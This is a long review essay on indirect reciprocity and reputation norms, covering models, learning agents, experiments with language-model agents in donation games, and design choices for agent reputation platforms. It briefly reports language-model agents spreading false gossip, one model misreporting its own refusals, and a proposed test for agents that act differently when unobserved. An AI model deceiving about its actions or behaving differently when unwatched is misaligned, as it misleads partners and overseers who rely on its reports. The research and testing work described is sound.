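An institution that announces one verdict on each agent removes disagreement entirely. In the model by Kessinger and Plotkin, each member of the institution judges one randomly chosen act by each agent, and the institution announces that the agent is good if enough members approve. The institution cannot fine defectors or reward cooperators.

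With a single judge using stern judging, discriminators keep defectors out if b/c exceeds 1/(1 − 2δ), which is about 1.04 when the error rate δ is 2 per cent. At that error rate, with b = 5 and c = 1, each agent earns (b − c)(1 − δ) = 3.92 per round. Without the judge it would earn nothing, so a rational agent would pay a tax of up to 3.92 per round to keep the judge.

The actual tax could be much lower in a large population. If 1,000 agents each pay 1 per cent of the maximum, a single judge receives 39.2 units per round, ten times what an untaxed agent earns.

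Agents can still gain by evading the tax. Kessinger and Plotkin let the institution audit agents at random and announce that any evader it catches is bad. Discriminators who evade the tax cannot spread if the chance of an audit in each round exceeds the tax divided by its maximum. If the tax is a quarter of its maximum, for example, the institution would have to audit each agent in more than a quarter of rounds.

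Defectors who evade are a smaller threat because they seldom have a good reputation to lose. By the model's formula, a b/c ratio of 1.09 is enough to keep them out when the tax is half the maximum and there are no audits.

A judge might also sell good verdicts. Kessinger and Plotkin show that auditing the judges often enough stops agents who pay bribes from spreading. They do not try to explain how a population would set up such an institution.

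### Forgiving some refusals

Under generous scoring, observers approve all help and forgive refusals with a fixed probability f. This rule can make every strategy earn the same when reputations are public. As with image scoring, observers ignore the recipient, so disagreements cannot spread.

At f = 0, this is ordinary image scoring, and agents who act on it are strict discriminators. At f = 1, agents who make no mistakes regard everyone as good and so help everyone. Intermediate values of f therefore fall between conditional and unconditional cooperation. Forgiveness repairs the damage from mistakes, but defectors also receive more help.

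If observers misread an act with probability δ, helping raises the chance of approval by (1 − f)(1 − 2δ). A good reputation is worth b, so defectors do not profit as long as

f < 1 − c/[(1 − 2δ)b]

For b = 5 and c = 1, the limit is 80 per cent without errors and 78 per cent if observers misread 5 per cent of acts. At b = 2, it is only 50 and 44 per cent. The payoffs for b = 5 and δ = 5 per cent, with no failed donations, are:

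| Refusals forgiven | Meetings that end in help | Forgiving agents earn | Rare ALLC earns | Rare ALLD earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2.00 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 93% | 3.74 | 3.85 | 2.15 |
| 78% | 99% | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 90% | 99% | 3.98 | 3.98 | 4.53 |

Forgiving agents never earn more than both rivals. Unconditional cooperators earn more than forgiving agents below the limit, and defectors earn more than forgiving agents above it. At the limit all three earn the same, as in the public version that Glynatsi and colleagues analysed.

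Observers can also consider several acts and overlook some bad ones. Lab Manager, a trade publication, describes a method like this from Joshua Plotkin's research group, called "look twice, forgive once".

The gossip model's equations give an idea of how well this could work without gossip. Suppose each stern judge looks at two random acts by every agent and calls the agent bad only if both seem bad. With error rates of 2 per cent, discriminators are in good standing 99.8 per cent of the time, and a rare defector only 4 per cent. When judges look at one act, discriminators are in good standing 50 per cent of the time.

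This requires twice as much observation. With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators also earn only about 0.001 more than unconditional cooperators, an advantage small enough for chance to override.

### Friends and strangers

Remembering how a few friends behaved is easier than keeping a private record of everyone. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) divides a large population into small neighbourhoods. Agents play tit-for-tat with neighbours and use public reputations to decide whether to cooperate with strangers. An agent's reputation follows the image scoring norm and depends on how it treats both neighbours and strangers. The model reduces the need for private records, but it does not solve the problem of disagreement about strangers because it assumes that reputations are public.

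Kawakatsu and colleagues find that this combination can resist both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, which discriminators under image scoring alone cannot do. An unconditional cooperator keeps helping its neighbour, who helps in return and so gains a good reputation. Strangers then help the neighbour, but it refuses most of them because they have bad reputations, so it earns more than the cooperator. A defector and its neighbour end up refusing each other, but the neighbour does better among strangers. Games with neighbours must therefore be common enough to keep out unconditional cooperators and rare enough to keep out defectors.

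In their example with one neighbour each, b = 3, c = 1 and error rates of 10 per cent, the equations put this range at about 42 to 54 per cent of games. The strategy resists both rivals there, but agents help in only 6 to 9 per cent of games. Intended help sometimes fails and nobody helps by accident, so tit-for-tat players eventually stop helping their neighbours altogether.

Agents can largely solve this by being forgiving, which here means helping a neighbour if either its last act in the neighbourhood or its public reputation was good. With error rates of 1.25 per cent and half of all games between neighbours, cooperation rises from about 1 to 95 per cent. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that this strategy can also resist both rivals when errors are rare. When errors are common, it is vulnerable if each agent has one neighbour but not if each has two. Overlooking a neighbour's refusal usually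 helps cooperation more than overlooking its bad public reputation.

### Reward learners with private records

None of these papers tests agents that learn from their own rewards. Uchida and Sasaki keep strategies fixed, while Hilbe and colleagues, Kessinger and Plotkin, and both models of gossip and friendship assume that agents copy others who earn more. Geng and colleagues study agents that learn this way, but in their reputation game each agent has one label that everyone shares. The COOPER agents come closer because each keeps its own scores, but they learned a very different norm.

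Stern judging should also collapse among reward learners, because the collapse does not depend on how agents adapt. Once opinions are random, helping no longer improves an agent's reputation, and a learner saves c by refusing to help.

The minimum amount of gossip should carry over approximately to learning agents. At that minimum, helping a partner the donor considers good raises the donor's chance of good standing with another observer by exactly c/b. A learner that discounts the future needs an increase of c/(γb), so it needs slightly more gossip.

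Private records also make learning harder, because an agent no longer has a single reputation label to use as an input. A Q-learner would need a substitute, such as the share of recent partners who helped it, to connect its own behavior with the gifts it later receives.

The result for friends and strangers probably does not carry over to reward learners, at least for strict tit-for-tat. In the example with 10 per cent errors and half of all games between neighbours, an agent that switches to helping everyone raises its own payoff from 0.14 to 1.42 per round, but its neighbour then earns 1.52. A neighbour that imitates higher earners therefore has no reason to copy the switch. A reward learner compares its payoff only with its own earlier payoffs, so it would switch to unconditional cooperation.

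## Language-model agents in reputation games

Language models can also play the donation game. The experimenter describes the rules in a prompt, adds the partner's record, and asks the model whether to help.

Language-model agents start with habits of generosity and blame, and probably some textbook game theory, from their training on human writing, whereas Q-learners start from a random table. The language-model agents read a reputation as text, so "she refused to help" means something to them before the first round, but a Q-learner has to learn what a label means. In the experiments below, the model's parameters stay fixed during play, and only the prompt text changes between rounds, for example through a longer history or the agent's own notes.

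A language model can work out from the rules, before its first move, that a bad reputation will lead others to withhold gifts later, which largely removes the problem of delayed credit. But its cooperation is harder to interpret. It may help because it has weighed the incentives, because training made it agreeable, or because it is repeating a known solution to a famous game.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

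*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can sustain cooperation without a central judge. Nine agents running on the same model played the one-sided donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each pair met once, making 36 meetings, and each agent was the donor only four times.

Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. The recipient then chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message about the donor of up to 150 words. The message goes into a permanent public log. Before acting, each agent reads this log, along with the record of its own meetings and its earlier reflections on them.

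The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. It also specifies whether the game continues indefinitely or ends after a known number of rounds. Both versions actually stop after 36 meetings, so only the description differs. In theory, a known ending rules out cooperation. No agent has a reason to help in the last round, so no agent has a reason to protect its reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start.

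The table shows the share of decisions in which donors helped, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues class the models in the last four rows as reasoning models.

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end | Gossip, no known end, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
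| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

The discount factor γ was 0.99 except in the last column. Gossip increased cooperation in every model. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini followed the theory closely, helping almost always when a good reputation would gain them more than they gave up by helping, and almost never otherwise. At γ = 0.1 it would not, because γ is below c/b = 0.2. GPT-4o Mini helped nearly everyone whenever there was gossip, even when refusing would have earned it more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, rather than inherently less cooperative as earlier work had suggested.

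### Does the help depend on the partner?

These comparisons show that some models' help depends on the rules of the game, but not that it depends on the partner. An agent that helped everyone whenever its reputation was at stake would produce the same results.

In one test, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never wrote messages. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated, which is evidence of discrimination. In a second test, the researchers added two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the attackers.

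However, the silent defector made discrimination unusually safe. Recipients write the reports, so a defector would normally report on a donor that refused it. This one wrote no reports, so refusing it could not damage a donor's reputation.

The same difficulty affects Zhu and colleagues' proof that gossip can support cooperation when γ is at least c/b. In the proof, recipients report every refusal, and donors permanently refuse anyone with a reported refusal. As under image scoring, a donor that refuses a known defector therefore gets a bad report. The donor would do better to help, so the strategy is not an equilibrium in that situation. Recipients could avoid this problem by reporting deserved refusals as acceptable. They can make that distinction in written gossip, but the published results do not show how often they did.

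Some of the gossip was false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3-235B condemned a donor for refusing when the donor had helped. When donors could also report on their own actions, Qwen3-235B never helped and reported this truthfully only 36 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek Reasoner always helped and always reported honestly.

### Textbook knowledge and changes to the prompt

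The prompts name the game and explain that future partners may act on the messages, which a Q-learner has to learn for itself. The main version also explains how to find an equilibrium by reasoning backwards from the last round if the game has a known end, and otherwise by checking whether changing a single move would increase the agent's payoff.

Zhu and colleagues removed this explanation in one test and the agents' reflections in another. They also replaced the written gossip with a signal of 0 or 1, either telling agents that 1 meant approval or leaving the meaning open. All of these tests used games with no known end and γ = 0.99:

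| Model | Full prompt | No equilibrium advice | No reflections | 0/1 signals, meaning given | 0/1 signals, meaning not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 87% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 58% | 100% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 91% | 98% | 47% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
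| o4-mini | 98% | 100% | 97% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 46% | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |

DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini cooperated without the equilibrium advice. But Zhu and colleagues report removing the advice only for games with no known end, so they do not show whether these models would refuse to cooperate in games with a known end without a reminder to reason backwards. The models could have worked out the standard solution themselves or recalled it from training. Their written reasoning, which uses phrases such as "one-shot deviation", fits either explanation.

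Much of the cooperation depended on a shared understanding of language. When the signals had no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent because, as one agent reasoned, nobody could count on a good signal bringing a later gift. With words like "praise" and "criticism", agents share the meaning from the start. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation may rely partly on associations with such words learned in training. Running all nine agents on one model probably also helps, since copies are likely to interpret a message in the same way.

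Results for the weaker models depended heavily on the prompt. Gemini's cooperation ranged from 60 to 98 per cent with written gossip, and Kimi's from 0 to 73 per cent. Each condition had five runs, so some of this variation is chance. Zhu and colleagues changed what the prompts contained but did not test paraphrases with the same content.

They also tested the effect of gossip in three other games. In a two-sided prisoner's dilemma with five agents, DeepSeek Reasoner again cooperated every time, but LLaMA 4 Maverick did so only 17 per cent of the time. In an investment game, one agent sends money, which is tripled, and the receiver decides how much to return. DeepSeek Reasoner invested nothing without gossip and 70 per cent of its money with it, whereas Kimi-K2 invested nothing in either case. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods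 from 11 to 99 per cent with DeepSeek Reasoner, but had almost no effect with o4-mini, whose sellers already chose high quality 82 per cent of the time.

RepuNet, described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), also combines gossip with direct experience. Each agent stores reputations for itself and its peers, and the connections between agents change as these reputations change. Zhu and colleagues note that this system starts with some altruistic agents, so its cooperation may depend on seeding.

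### Extracting a norm from a model's verdicts

In other experiments, models judge instead of playing. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave each of 21 models 43,200 short stories. A typical story casts the model as someone who knows Liam and Alice and remembers Alice as good or bad. Alice asks for help, and Liam helps or does not. The model must then call Liam "good" or "bad".

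The stories combined five phrasings, nine contexts and every ordered pair of 16 names with the two actions and the two reputations. That gives 10,800 stories for each of the four cases a second-order norm has to judge. The share of "good" answers in each case is the model's norm, so a norm here consists of four probabilities instead of four fixed verdicts. Some of them were:

| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
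|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |

All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Fifteen of the 21 models had approval rates above 95 per cent for helping bad recipients, but approval rates for refusing them ranged from 1 to 84 per cent. Most norms therefore lay between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B was between image scoring and shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

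Within most model families, newer or larger versions moved towards simple standing. The Gemma and Llama families did not follow this pattern.

### What cooperation would these norms produce?

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who all adopt one model's verdicts, use the three usual strategies and copy those who earn more. With public reputations, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and error rates of 1 per cent, the standard norms produced these cooperation rates:

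- Stern judging: 96 per cent.
- Simple standing: 75 per cent.
- Image scoring: 51 per cent.
- Shunning: 24 per cent.

Most of the models' norms fell between 50 and 75 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B's norm did best with public reputations but led to almost no cooperation with private ones, as expected of a norm close to stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, led to moderate cooperation in both cases.

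The stability conditions from Glynatsi and colleagues help explain these results. With public reputations and the same parameters, discriminators keep out defectors if observers approve of helping a good recipient at least 21 percentage points more often than of refusing one. They keep out unconditional cooperators unless observers approve of helping a bad recipient at least 21 points more often than of refusing one. Twenty of the 21 published norms keep out defectors, but only those of Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also keep out unconditional cooperators, which Grok 2's norm narrowly fails to do.

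GPT-4o's norm seems to allow justified refusals but fails to protect discriminators. It approves of 69 per cent of refusals to help a bad recipient and almost all decisions to help one, a difference of 31 points. An agent that helps everyone therefore has a slightly better reputation than a discriminator and earns slightly more.

### How far the verdicts depend on wording

Changing only the names in a story, and so the apparent gender or region of the two people, moved the average approval rate by up to nearly 10 percentage points. Context had a larger effect, with models almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the story specified the help needed and its cost than when it was vague. A model may therefore judge by something close to simple standing in one setting and image scoring in another.

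Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help, so Pires and colleagues calculated the two models' norms from the remaining replies.

They also added instructions to the prompts for four of the models. Telling a model that the goal was to maximise cooperation moved its norm towards image scoring. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62 to 87 per cent, and approval of refusing them fell from 70 to 44 per cent. With public reputations, this change would let unconditional cooperators invade, so the instruction could undermine the cooperation it was meant to maximise.

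Asking Phi-4 what it would have done in the donor's place was more useful. This raised its approval of refusing bad recipients from 53 to 84 per cent, enough for discriminators to keep out unconditional cooperators. But asking Llama 3.1 8B to imagine everyone judging as it did led it to rate nearly every donor as bad, including those who had helped good recipients.

Because the prompts told everyday stories instead of naming a game, the models were less likely to be repeating game theory. But the models never had to help anyone themselves. The conditional cooperation in the simulation comes from discriminators that Pires and colleagues added, so the study measures whether a model's verdicts would support conditional cooperation, not whether the model cooperates conditionally.

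Wei and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their three-player game. They called the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded words and asked for each verdict 50 times. When given only the rules and reputations, both models gave verdicts close to those of image scoring. This casts some doubt on the trend towards simple standing, although the task was different.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models either a summary of the leading eight or the goal of sustaining cooperation and resisting free riders. Both prompts made the models more willing to approve of refusing, mostly when both partners were bad. Stable cooperation in this game also requires approving when a good agent refuses because of a single bad partner, but the models did so in only a minority of cases. They seem to have made the obvious extension of the two-player principle, which is wrong in this game. Recalling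 the leading eight is therefore not enough to judge well in a different game. Wei and colleagues also ran the test with the words "cooperate" and "defect" to check the neutral labels.

### Early evidence from cultural evolution

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early demonstration that groups of language-model agents can become more cooperative. Twelve agents each wrote down a strategy and played 12 rounds of a donation game in which donors could give any share of their resources and recipients got double the amount given. No pair met twice. Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

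After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed inconsistently with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. The three Claude runs in which cooperation grew began with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent, while the other two began with 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, similar to the tipping points among Q-learners, but five runs are too few to establish one.

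The written strategies are clearly conditional. One tenth-generation Claude agent based its donation mainly on the recipient's last gift, within limits of 28 and 89 per cent. It gave about 25 per cent to very stingy recipients and never refused completely. It also used second-order information, giving less if the recipient's previous partner had been stingy, whereas simple standing would excuse the recipient for having given such a partner little.

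It is less clear that selection caused the increase in cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so donations could have grown simply because Claude tends to rewrite advice more generously. In Claude's best run, selection favoured generous agents in only six generations, which could easily happen by chance. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge the possible bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises the same problem and includes a control without selection, but its experiment uses a different game.

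Vallinder and Hughes told agents that the game was a contest for survival, but did not systematically test other wordings. The models they used are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models would do.

### When even-handed agents turn out to be conditional

The newest study, Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), used a related game to test 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including gpt-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds, each time between one member of their own group and one member of the other. Chen then asked them to divide ten more points, and this time they could also keep points for themselves.

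In this ordinary version, gpt-6-astra gave both candidates five points in 590 of 592 replies, which looks like unconditional fairness. Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones. The table shows how many more points agents gave to the candidate from their own group than to the other candidate:

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this outsider was generous and this insider stingy |
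|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |

The fairness of gpt-6-astra was conditional, but the live games did not show this. It began by splitting evenly and so did every copy it met, so it never saw behaviour that would have changed its choice. The same problem arises in telling discriminators from unconditional cooperators when everyone is in good standing. Researchers can solve it by scripting bad behaviour into the history instead of waiting for an agent to misbehave.

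In the last column, an individual's record outweighed group behaviour for all but the four smallest of the 15 OpenAI models. The stingy and generous acts in that comparison were directed at the agent itself, so they test direct reciprocity as much as reputation. In a test closer to indirect reciprocity, the history showed a group member caught cheating, and 14 of the 15 models gave that member almost nothing, although the cheating had not targeted them.

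Group names alone produced a median bias of about 6 points when agents could not keep points, and so lost nothing by giving, but about 2 points when they could keep them. Chen also tried four versions of the prompt. The effect of the groups' past behaviour persisted in all four for the nine stronger models, but for gpt-4.1-mini it fell from 3.8 points to about zero in a plain-prose version.

Chen's agents also differed from people in ways that make it less likely they were simply reciting. Psychologists find that people judge wrongdoers in their own group more harshly than outsiders who do the same thing. The smaller models and o3 were more lenient towards a cheater in their own group.

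## Choices for builders of reputation systems

A company that deploys an agent must decide whether the agent should help everyone or only partners in good standing. The operator of a platform where agents meet must decide who can register, who can report on whom, and how to turn reports into reputations. These decisions affect each other because a conditional agent acts on the platform's records.

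### Whom should an agent help?

With b = 5 and c = 1, an act of help creates 4 units of value even if the recipient is a defector. Refusing to help a defector loses those 4 units, so it benefits the group only if it changes how agents behave later. This is the best argument for unconditional helpfulness. An agent that helps everyone also never turns away a partner whom observers have misjudged, and it avoids the feuds that stern judging causes when observers keep private records. It also cannot learn to refuse an entire minority, which agents do under some group-based norms.

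An agent that cooperates unconditionally needs no records about anyone, and its owner can describe its behaviour in one sentence. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that reputation systems for widely deployed agents would require monitoring, which raises privacy concerns.

The argument for conditional cooperation is that other agents adapt and, as Hammond and colleagues point out, can exploit an agent committed to cooperating whatever happens. COOPER already helped unconditional cooperators slightly less than conditional ones. Unconditional helpers also give a self-interested learner no reason to help.

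However, a platform does not need every agent to cooperate conditionally. With b = 5 and c = 1, defecting no longer gives an advantage once about 20 per cent of agents are discriminators, as with seeding, and the rest can help everyone.

A platform that has many unconditional helpers and uses stern judging would penalise its most generous members for helping bad partners. Simple standing avoids this, but Smit and Santos's learners rarely cooperated under it.

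Unconditional help is the better policy when requests take few resources to fulfill, when records are unreliable, or when one owner controls all the agents. Conditional cooperation is better when helping takes many resources, records are accurate, and strangers can learn to exploit unconditional help. An agent can also combine the two by granting small requests to anyone and checking the requester's record before granting large ones.

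A conditional agent that meets some partners repeatedly can judge them by its own experience as well as by reports. *A Unified Model of Direct and Indirect Reciprocity in Multichannel Games* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sources of information when pairs of agents play two prisoner's dilemmas at once. By its formula, using reports makes cooperation easier to sustain only if the chance of meeting the same partner again is below one minus four times the reports' error rate. That chance must be below 80 per cent if reports are wrong 5 per cent of the time, and below 20 per cent if they are wrong 20 per cent of the time.

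### Testing which policy an agent has

Since a high cooperation rate does not reveal an agent's policy, a tester should script the partners' records and measure how the agent responds.

*Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025) describes behaviour with two numbers that suit such a test: the probability p of cooperating with a partner last seen cooperating, and the probability q of cooperating with one last seen defecting. An unconditional cooperator has p = q = 1, an unconditional defector has p = q = 0, and a strict discriminator has p = 1 and q = 0.

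If the agent can read what its partner did and to whom, four records are enough to show which norm it applies:

| Partner's last recorded act | Unconditional cooperator | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | help | help | help | help | help |
| Refused a good agent | help | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Helped a bad agent | help | help | help | refuse | refuse |
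| Refused a bad agent | help | refuse | help | help | refuse |

A small test could use 40 partners with each of the four records and 40 newcomers with no record, for 200 decisions in total. If the agent helps 39, 3, 37 and 34 of the partners in the four rows, it is a conditional cooperator that judges roughly by simple standing. The rates of help in the first two rows differ by 0.90, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.09.

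The average of this gap over all agents on a platform is g, the extra chance of help that a good label brings. The test therefore also shows whether g is above the level learners need, which is about 0.2 when b = 5 and c = 1.

If the agent helps all 40 partners who refused a good agent, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it refuses such partners less than about 7 per cent of the time. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a refusal. The trials should differ in names, setting and wording, because language models' verdicts change with all three, and repeating one prompt mostly measures the response to that prompt. In half the trials, the tester should tell the agent that nobody will learn what it did, because an agent that helps good partners only to protect its own reputation may stop when it thinks it is unobserved.

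### Why a short trial can mislead

Agents that keep learning can change after they pass a test. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) simulated two learners who share an environment that defection can degrade. Two runs started from almost identical points near the edge between two basins of attraction. In both, the learners seemed to have settled after about 180 steps and stayed put for more than 200 more. Then one pair moved to cooperation and the other to defection, which a 300-step trial would have missed.

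Barfuss and colleagues propose measuring a group's cooperative intelligence by the size of its cooperative basin, the set of starting strategies that lead to cooperation. A builder can estimate this by starting many runs from random strategies and counting how many end in cooperation. In their simulations, average cooperation rose smoothly as agents gave more weight to the future, while individual runs switched abruptly from one outcome to the other.

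The outcome also depended on history. As the discount factor slowly rose, defecting learners switched to cooperation at about 0.83. As it fell again, cooperation lasted until about 0.7. A platform with similar dynamics could relax its incentives somewhat once cooperation was established, but if cooperation then collapsed, returning to the incentives that had sustained it might not restore it. The agents in these experiments had no reputations, so the numbers do not carry over to reputation systems.

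A high level of cooperation is not always best for the agents. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents earn more by taking turns to defect than by always cooperating. Builders should therefore measure agents' payoffs as well as how often they cooperate.

### New identities that erase a bad record

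If newcomers start in good standing, a defector that can register again under a new name can always appear to be in good standing. It receives 5 and gives nothing, while an honest agent earns 4. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) works out how much cooperation can survive when new names are free.

In the model, a fixed share of players leaves after each round and newcomers replace them. Players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a lone defector earns 2, its victim loses 1, and two defectors earn nothing. Everyone can see the history of every name. If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by defecting only against those who misbehaved in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a player can defect and return as a newcomer.

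The remedy is to make newcomers pay their dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes refuse them. An established player that defects has to start again and pay the dues a second time, so changing names no longer pays. When the population is large and mistakes are very rare, the cost depends on how quickly players come and go:

| Players replaced each round | Chance that an established player refuses a newcomer | Loss of total payoff |
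|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5% |
| 25% | 76% | 14% |

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better. The loss could be large for software agents, since their owners can create and delete them within minutes.

The same reasoning gives a smaller penalty in the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. An agent saves 1 by refusing to help and then changing its name. If others refuse newcomers 20 per cent of the time, the agent loses 1 on average at its next meeting, which cancels the gain, and any higher rate leaves it worse off. Treating every newcomer as bad would also work, but it means refusing them five times as often as necessary.

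An entry fee also discourages new names, but it is hard to set when players differ in wealth. Suppose a rich player values money at a hundredth of what a poor one does, and players stay for ten rounds on average. In this model the fee must be about 100 to stop the rich player from defecting and re-registering, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 in its lifetime, so it would not join.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single name per community without revealing who the person is. A player creates a new name, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an intermediary under its real identity. The intermediary checks that the player has not had a name before and signs the disguised version. The signature remains valid after the player removes the disguise, so others can see that the name is genuine, but nobody else, including the intermediary, knows whose it is.

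Proof of personhood systems use biometrics or social connections to check that each participant is a different person. They do not carry over to AI agents, because an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified person or organisation that is accountable for it, so that a platform can disregard many endorsements from one source. The platform's operator must then decide whether all of a company's agents share a reputation. If they do, one faulty agent damages the reputation of thousands of others, but if they don't, the company can escape a bad reputation by replacing the agent.

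Standards bodies have begun to work on agent identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a series of posts on identity, authentication and authorisation with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), followed by *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that several groups discussed the topic at the Internet Engineering Task Force's meeting in San Francisco, and asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person it acts for. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that GLEIF and FIDO are among the identity industry organisations building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. Most of this work is about who an agent is and what it may do, so an agent can be verified and still defect.

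### A reputation registry in use

ERC-8004 is an open protocol with a reputation system. It lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and lets other parties publish feedback about it. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to other chains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three chains up to 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file with a live service address.

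To find fake reviewers, they traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers who shared the same first sender. This evidence is indirect, since one exchange may fund the accounts of many unrelated customers. They also found reviewers giving the same scores and tags to long lists of agents, one after another, which suggests automation.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
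|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The third row shows how fake feedback weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose each partner reads one random report about an agent and helps if it is favourable, and that only the unflagged reports depend on what the agent did. With b = 5, cooperating is then worth 0.586 × 5 = 2.93 on Ethereum, which is more than the cost of 1. It is worth only 0.37 on Base and 0.19 on BNB Smart Chain, so a self-interested agent would not cooperate there.

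The way the protocol averages scores makes manipulation even easier. Its summary function accepts almost any number as a score and returns a plain mean. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. Limiting scores to 0–100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that a typical one could still reach 90 with one more perfect score. The protocol's specification includes a warning against averaging all feedback and leaves filtering to outside services, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems it relies on did not yet exist.

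They recommend using a median, limiting each reviewer's influence, grouping reviewers who seem to have the same owner, and making feedback cost more when more money depends on it. They have not tested these changes. They also want each report to refer to a payment or a completed task. This would help, although an attacker could still pay itself from a second account. The requirement also has a serious drawback for indirect reciprocity. An agent that refuses to help leaves no payment or completed task to refer to, so the registry would miss the refusals that discriminators need to know about.

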